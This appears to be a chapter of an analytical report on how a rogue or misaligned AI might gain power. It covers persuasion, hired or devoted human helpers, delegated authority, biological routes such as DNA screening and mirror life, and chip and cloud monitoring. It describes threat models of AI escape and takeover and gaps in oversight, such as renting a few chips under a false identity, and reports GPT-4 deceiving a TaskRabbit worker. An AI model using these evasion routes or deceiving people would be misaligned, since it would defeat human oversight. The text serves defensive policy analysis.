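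### From opinions to costly actions

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

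The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions. Facts and evidence worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but it mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause.

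An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already sympathise with its request than to convert opponents. The same pattern would limit it when it needs a particular guard or engineer who has no such sympathy.

AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the study with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

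Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors gave up pennies they had just received. Someone who let a stranger into a server room would risk their job and perhaps a prison sentence. Nobody could ethically test how often people would agree to do that, so these studies can't show it. They show that the effect on actions can't be inferred from the effect on opinions, so it is unsafe to assume either that a 14-point shift would produce saboteurs or that it wouldn't.

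Deception can get people to do things they would refuse to do if they knew the consequences. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals only had to convince the employee that the instruction came from the boss, not persuade them to steal.

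Participants in most of these studies were paid for their attention, which is the biggest difference between the laboratory and ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion on people who weren't asked to discuss politics. In the study, 3,160 people received a chatbot to use for whatever they liked. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. It rarely came up, though the chatbots were persuasive when it did. Eight weeks of these attempts moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open argument about basic income moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

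### People who already act for AI systems

An AI could get people to act for it by hiring them, without changing their beliefs. In 2023, during tests by METR, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the task and helped the model carry it out, so the episode is better evidence that the model would deceive people than that it could manage a workforce.

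RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands such as collecting parcels or attending meetings. A Wired reporter who signed up that month earned nothing and found that several of the jobs were publicity for AI companies, which suggests there was little real demand from agents at first. An agent with an email address and a way to pay could also hire people through ordinary freelance websites, so closing specialised sites like RentAHuman wouldn't prevent it from finding workers. Checks on who is paying would help more, because they apply wherever the agent finds its workers.

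Other people act for an AI system because they care about it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

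Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o in service because they liked it, and they briefly succeeded. There is no good evidence that the model was trying to organise its own defence. The episode still suggests that a misaligned AI that wants to keep running might have people campaign for it, though a legal, public campaign is very different from helping an AI escape.

Attachment to chatbots and beliefs about them have occasionally led people to take greater personal risks. In 2022, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, published conversations with it and tried to get it a lawyer. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A companion chatbot had encouraged him, but he was psychotic and already had the plan. Such cases are rare and are weak evidence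 of how ordinary users would act, but an AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people could encounter many unusual ones.

### Authority that institutions hand over

A misaligned AI might not need to recruit anybody if institutions gave it authority because they thought it would do a better job. It would then have chips, electricity, staff and a legal right to give instructions. Customer checks wouldn't stop it, because the customer would be a real bank, army or ministry.

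In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use if accident statistics show they are safer.

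Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who told the New York Times in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

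Rival executives rejected handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept it, and Altman called it a "terrible idea", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

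Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

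The companies compete for customers and political support, so each has an interest in making the others sound reckless. Their stated positions are also closer than the argument suggests. All of them say people should stay in control, and all are building systems that do more and more work on their own. Some people outside Anthropic do hold the view that Axios described. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want people to be ruled by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety.

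Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it gets harder to apply as an AI takes on more tasks. An AI that assesses one loan application is completing a task. If every bank uses it for every application, it largely decides who can buy a house, even though no parliament gave it that power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies this gradual loss of control as a systemic risk, which doesn't require any single AI system to behave badly.

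The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker when the AI might be misaligned. A car's accident record is good evidence of how it will drive next year because it will be on the same roads, but an AI's record under human supervision tells us less about what it would do once nobody could overrule it. A well-behaved AI and one that was waiting for more authority could have identical records. It would be sensible to keep the power to take a job back from the AI, but that requires people who still know how to do the job.

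### What limits the route

Attention is the main limit on mass persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but the field experiment suggests that most of their conversations give an AI little opportunity to argue for anything. A rogue AI running outside its developer's systems would also need accounts to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on messaging and social platforms to become stricter as AI improves.

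Trust also affects how well an AI can persuade people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to persuade. But studies have not found that labelling a message as written by AI makes it less persuasive. People seem to resist an AI they think is against them more than they resist AI in general.

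For the most dangerous actions, the small number of people with access is a stronger limit than attention or trust. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to do something seriously harmful for an AI. An AI that asked a million people would find about 1,000 helpers. But if only 50 people could open a particular laboratory or release a particular shipment, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 5 percent.

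The AI would also risk exposure each time it asked. If each of those 50 people had a 5 percent chance of reporting the request, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one did. This protection works only if people recognise that something is wrong. The Arup employee at first doubted the message asking for a secret payment, but the video call removed those doubts. An AI could also choose whom to ask, so it could do better than asking 50 people at random.

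Some organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. In a US nuclear missile launch centre, for example, one officer can't launch a missile alone. If an AI had a one in ten chance of persuading each officer, and they decided independently, its chance of persuading both would be one in 100. The second officer may also report the first. But if both rely on the same false warning, their decisions aren't independent, and the chance of persuading both could be close to one in ten. Two-person rules therefore protect best when the second person has a separate source of information.

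### When AI does more of the work

Human approval is a bottleneck because people read slowly. A reviewer who gets 20 requests in an eight-hour day can spend 24 minutes on each. If AI agents send 2,000, the reviewer has about 14 seconds for each and will probably approve most without understanding them. The organisation can hire more reviewers, let requests wait, or use AI to check them, and competition makes the last option tempting. Claude already wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

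Delegation also weakens the limit on attention. The chatbots in the field experiment had to wait for someone to mention the economy. When an AI advises a company on security, the people who make the decisions ask it about security every day, so it doesn't need to steer the conversation or get past an identity check. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

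Trust is likely to grow as well, often for good reasons. Someone whose AI assistant has been right 500 times would waste effort checking the next answer as carefully as the first. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. At that point they could still refuse an AI's advice but would have little basis for deciding when to refuse it.

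The risk of exposure falls when fewer people see the work. A fraud that once needed six employees might need one employee and five AI agents, and the agents may knowingly go along with it, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. AI monitors can catch things human colleagues would miss, as the companies' own monitoring has, but copies of one model may share blind spots or an unintended aim.

Organisations that delegate work to AIs can still maintain two-person rules if they limit them to the few actions that matter most and don't let an AI fill either role. This takes little extra work when such actions are rare. A laboratory can have two people examine every request for a dangerous virus, though a bank handles too many card payments to do the same.

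## Self-replicating biology

An outbreak of disease needs less starting material than any other low-mass route, because organisms and viruses copy themselves using what they find around them. In 1859, Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in south-eastern Australia. By the 1920s, the country had as many as 10 billion by some estimates. That is about 29 doublings, and the land supplied nearly all the material. If Austin had released a thousand times as many rabbits, they would have reached the same number only ten doublings sooner. The eventual damage therefore depends very little on the size of the first batch, and far more on how fast something reproduces and what holds it back.

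Outbreaks also have limits, because people become immune, avoid one another and treat the sick. Most die out long before they become pandemics. Nobody can steer an outbreak once it has started, and it might kill the people who keep the AI's power on, so an AI that wanted influence would have little use for one. The danger comes mainly from an AI that wants destruction or doesn't care about its own survival, and from people who get an AI's help. Disease was also the scenario that RAND's team could not rule out as a cause of human extinction.

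### Designing and making

A biological design is information, so an AI can produce it on the chips it already has and send it anywhere. But making, testing and spreading something biological is physical work that requires a laboratory and people with hands-on experience.

Designing a vaccine can take far less time than making and testing it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after Moderna had made enough doses and tested them on about 30,000 volunteers. A better AI could have saved some of the two days but not much of the eleven months. The gap would be smaller for somebody who wants to do harm, because they would not have to prove that their product is safe.

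A more recent example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, a task biologists usually give to specialised models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, but most of the designs failed. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs worked, or 10.9 percent. The original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the specialised models, reported a success rate of 19 percent. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. In a second round, the GPT-6 models altered parts of existing small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound.

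OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion 43.7 percent to 27.8 percent on a computer benchmark of protein design, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. This is impressive progress in design but weaker evidence about dangerous biology, because a protein that binds to a target is far simpler than an organism and doesn't copy itself. OpenAI also needed a protein company, Onava, to find out which designs worked.

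### The trial of 153 beginners

If laboratory skill is the bottleneck, a chatbot might ease it by teaching people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together modelled a difficult biological procedure. Everyone could search the Internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

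Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to be meaningful. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The people using AI also considered it less helpful at the end than they had near the beginning.

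AI may still have helped despite this result. The team had expected about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The benefit looks modest, and the data probably rule out a very large one for beginners using those models.

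AI helps beginners much more with computer-based biology tasks than with lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the Internet. Accuracy on these tasks and success in the lab are different measures, so the ratio between them is hard to interpret, but the larger gain on computer tasks fits the split between design and physical work.

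The trial was easier than real life in that participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or obtain materials. In other ways, it may understate the risk. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and a rogue AI looking for human helpers would presumably prefer them to beginners. Some participants also hardly used the AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never showed it a photograph of their work.

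The models tested are also old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic's models got far better at Palisade's hacking test in the nine months after Opus 4. Skill at a laboratory bench may not improve as fast, because a person still does the physical work. But a trial from the summer of 2025 can't show what the models of December 2026 could teach.

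### What the developers have concluded

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, so this threshold in effect tests whether expertise is still a bottleneck.

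In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) says the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the second threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

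The first of these judgements can be reconciled with the trial, in which AI made little difference to people with almost no experience. The models Anthropic was judging were more than a year newer, and a company deciding on safeguards has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Repeating the trial for every model would also be hard, because it took eight weeks and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that.

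Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Verifying customers makes it harder for a person to misuse the model, but does much less to limit a misaligned model, which already has the knowledge that the safeguards keep from customers. Filters on the developer's servers might still catch what such a model wrote to other people.

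### Checks on DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA by sending a sequence online to a company, which makes the DNA and delivers it. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and investigate any match. They can also check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA.

DNA synthesis is the step that turns a design into a physical object, and it passes the four tests better than most chokepoints in the chip or power industries. Refusing an order takes effect at once, before anyone is harmed, and doesn't affect other customers. Screening also works however small the order, because a supplier can recognise a dangerous sequence by its content. A rogue AI that rents 16 chips, by contrast, looks like thousands of other small customers.

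In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe synthetic DNA as "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". They work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the trial of beginners. Their targets for 2030 include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate researchers, who use it to develop vaccines and medicines.

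Some laboratories make their own DNA with benchtop synthesisers, so the check has to happen inside the machine. Contract laboratories, which do experiments for paying customers, can ask the same questions about identity and purpose as a DNA supplier. The scientists who do the work can also ask what it is for. An AI that hired such a laboratory would need a cover story that would convince a specialist, and each extra question would give it another chance to make a mistake.

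### The law in late 2026

Nucleic acid synthesis screening in the United States began as voluntary. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules.

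The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, except for limited offline use under approved conditions.

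The 2024 rules relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Under the new rules, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will set the standards and test both suppliers and screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

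It binds only people and organisations that take federal money, because it works through research grants. Bills in both houses of Congress would require screening across the wider market, and NTI wants Congress to merge and pass them early in 2027. The bills have unusually broad support. GEN (2026), a biotechnology magazine, reported in June that supporters of an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping ranged from the heads of the major AI companies to AI sceptics. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other firms would have to operate, but it could still be a good safeguard.

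Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asked suppliers to screen orders and customers but did not legally require it. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make such checks compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

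### Mirror life

Screening compares orders with things already known to be dangerous. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

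Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The predators and viruses that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. Sceptics doubt that it could find enough food in a world of ordinary molecules. The 38 scientists had considered this and still thought the possible harm was too great to take the chance. Their warning is more persuasive because several of them were arguing against their own earlier work towards making mirror cells.

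The 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require a large research effort. It recommended that nobody make one and that funders not pay for attempts. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines.

Institutions have mostly followed their advice so far, though through recommendations and funding decisions rather than laws. In February 2025, scientists, funders and others at a conference in California signed a statement against creating mirror life, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has supported research on synthetic cells, said it would not fund such work. Later that year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

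For now, the physical bottleneck is strong. A rogue AI could not get a mirror bacterium made without years of work by some of the few laboratories with the right skills, whose staff have now heard the warning. But the ten-year estimate dates from 2024 and assumed that scientists would work at roughly the usual pace. If AI speeds up biology, the bottleneck will weaken even if no misaligned AI ever tries to make mirror bacteria. Setting limits on this work early is therefore sensible, because scientists can give up a project much more easily when nobody has finished it.

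### Molecular machines

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence could do without human industry by designing microscopic, non-biological machines that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air.

The main objection is that such machines would take a long time to develop, because designers can't predict everything that happens at that scale and would have to learn by trial and error. Suppose a machine had ten parts, each with the same 10.9 percent chance of working the first time as GPT-6.2's protein designs. If nobody tested anything until the machine was complete, the chance that all ten parts worked would be about one in four billion. Testing each part separately would produce ten working parts after only about 92 tests on average, though the designers would then have to make the parts work together. An AI would therefore be at a severe disadvantage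 if it couldn't run experiments, but it might move quickly if it had a good laboratory.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that intelligence sometimes replaces experiments. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, although measuring a single one in the laboratory could take years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that people had measured over half a century. Nobody has similar data for self-copying machines, because nobody has built such a machine.

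Another objection is that living cells and brains already use energy very efficiently, which may leave less room for machines that far outclass them. But an AI could make up for poor efficiency by using more energy. The need for experiments seems a better reason to doubt that molecular machines would arrive suddenly, though it gives little indication of what AIs could do with many years and good laboratories.

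### Defences that work whatever the source

Hospitals and health agencies can fight an outbreak without knowing whether it came from nature, an accident, a person or an AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives detection, response and resilience their own chapters alongside prevention, and treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems.

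Because outbreaks can grow exponentially, even a small one is dangerous, and detecting it early is valuable. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it with one thirty-second as many cases. Testing wastewater helps because infected people often shed a virus's genetic material before they see a doctor, and one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city. Laboratories usually test for specific known diseases. Broader genetic surveillance sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it may detect a new one, but it costs more, and someone has to distinguish real threats from the many harmless microbes.

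Protective equipment works before anyone has identified the disease. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of the particles used to test it, and reusable respirators last for years with new filters. If a reusable respirator costs $30, a government could equip a million workers in hospitals, power stations and water plants for $30 million. The workers need the respirators before an outbreak starts, because demand will then rise faster than factories can expand production.

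Cleaner indoor air protects people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs. Tripling the rate at which a building clears germs this way cuts their average concentration in the air to about a third, although people standing close together benefit less. Cleaner air also reduces colds and flu, so schools and offices benefit from the spending even in years without a pandemic.

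Vaccines usually give the best protection against a particular disease, but they arrive last. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Moderna needed eleven months for its COVID-19 vaccine. AI can speed up the design, but that took only two days, so most of the time saved would have to come from faster trials and from factories already built and staffed when the outbreak begins.

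## What monitoring follows from the bottlenecks that hold

People who want to detect a rogue AI need to look where it can't easily avoid leaving traces, and those places depend on what it is trying to do. An AI that wants to grow needs a great many chips, so it could show up in records of who makes and owns them. An AI that only wants to keep running needs perhaps 16, too few to stand out in those records, but the owner of those chips can check who is using them.

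| What to watch | Who would watch it | What it could reveal | Main cost besides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip makers and governments | Large stocks that nobody has declared | Trade secrets |
| Large clusters | Governments and inspectors | Forbidden training, or a rogue AI that is expanding | Access to commercial and military sites |
| Chip locations | Chip makers | Smuggled chips | The maker's power over its customers |
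| Cloud customers | Cloud companies | False identities and unexplained growth | Delay and lost privacy for honest customers |
| A developer's own agents | The developer | A rogue deployment that is still small | Privacy of staff and customers |
| Public traces | Independent researchers | Deceptive or unexpected behaviour | False accusations |
| Incident reports | Regulators | A pattern across several companies | Disclosure of company secrets |

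### A register of chips

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain advanced AI if they came to see it as too dangerous. Barnett, who works at MIRI, bases the answer on a proposed international agreement. Under it, states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that only those centres received new chips. Equipment there would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. States would also restrict research that undermined the limit and verify one another's compliance.

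Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold each year, a register of only new chips would cover 60 percent of the stock after one year and 84 percent after two. But it would miss the chips sold before it began, which by late 2026 amounted to roughly 40 million H100-equivalents.

Registering large clusters would identify many of those older chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and their owners know what chips they have. Inspecting them need not be expensive. If governments stationed five inspectors at each of the 96 very large sites on Epoch AI's November list, at $250,000 a year per inspector, the total would be $120 million a year, about the cost of renting 3,400 to 5,500 H100s.

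Getting permission for inspections would be harder than paying for them. Barnett points out that states may keep chips in secret military data centres, and that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it had hidden nothing. The START treaties offer some precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use those chips.

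### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Because running a model takes so few chips, Barnett's regime focuses on training and would let people keep using existing models as long as they were not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a dangerous one, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including small ones.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the developer couldn't prove to another government that no copies remained. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and ordinary training creates many copies because developers spread the model across many chips and regularly save its state. An inspector who watches someone destroy a disk can confirm only that one copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett thinks the creation of such a model should at least lead governments to monitor what its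 developer runs and to watch for attempts to take the weights out.

This is a strong argument for acting before a dangerous model exists. It applies to a rogue AI too, since investigators who shut down every copy they could find would not know whether they had missed one.

It is hard to decide which models are dangerous enough. Barnett's definition includes systems that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic one, or that somebody could modify to do so. On a strict reading, some current models may qualify, given METR's doubts in November about Anthropic's mid-July models and automated research. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should wait, though building a register would commit them to much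 less than banning a training run.

### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls are a test of how well governments can track chips, because smugglers have been moving restricted ones to China for years. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

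Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ somewhat, but this gap is consistent with smugglers having sent more than $3 billion of chips along that route.

The court cases involve large sums. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. One defendant pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro denies the charges. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes charges against the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million of servers.

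On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang had not previously acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

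A leak of three percent of the world's chips amounts to 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hold about 41,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. Gathered in one place, those chips could train three models the size of Grok 4 at the same time in about three months. Knowing who first bought a chip is therefore not enough unless somebody also checks where it goes next.

The smuggling record is somewhat more encouraging about catching a rogue AI. The smugglers had front companies, accomplices and buyers, and prosecutors still found some of them. An AI that needed hundreds of thousands of chips would require similar help, and anyone involved could expose it. An AI that needed only 16 could rent them legally under a false name, so tracking exports would do little to find it.

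### Location checks and American law

The Chip Security Act would require American authorities to track advanced chips after export. On 4 December it was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the three bills for the first time the day before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

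The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose from several, such as audits at the buyer's site or signals that verify a chip's location. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the deadlines are far too long. They are upper limits, so the department could move faster. But if it took the full year and recent growth rates continued, chips sold during that year would provide more than half of the world's AI computing power by the end of it.

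In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But his account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds (specialised cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are.

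The software uses server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Travel times limit how far away a chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the computer that sent the message. A slow answer is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

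Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is probably 1 percent of the world's stock or less. The software is free for customers, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring more chips.

A location check can show that a server has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a rogue AI has taken over a server that hasn't moved, because it doesn't reveal what a chip is doing. It would mainly help investigators who had already found suspicious activity and needed to know which building to go to.

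Barnett wants stronger checks on the next generation of chips, which would have to keep confirming their location to work. This would make tracking much harder to ignore. It would also give whoever ran the system power over computers in other countries, which their governments might not accept. Beijing already objects to the American bills, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A register meant to restrain AI everywhere would need China's cooperation, and laws written to hold China back make that harder to get.

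### What cloud companies know about their customers

A cloud company can record who rents its chips, how many, for how long and who pays. It can then notice a false identity or an account that has grown tenfold without explanation, without reading what customers are computing. These records would be most useful against a rogue AI running outside its developer's systems.

The strictest recent checks have a different purpose. Before allocating any chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds to list their customers and how much computing each one needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires an overseas data centre to get an American licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more computing than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

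A limit of that size makes sense for finding companies that train or serve large models. Finding a small rogue AI would instead require checking whether a real person is responsible for the account. Banks already do this, and some are adapting their checks to AI agents. A cloud company could do the same for anyone renting AI chips and repeat the check when an account grows.

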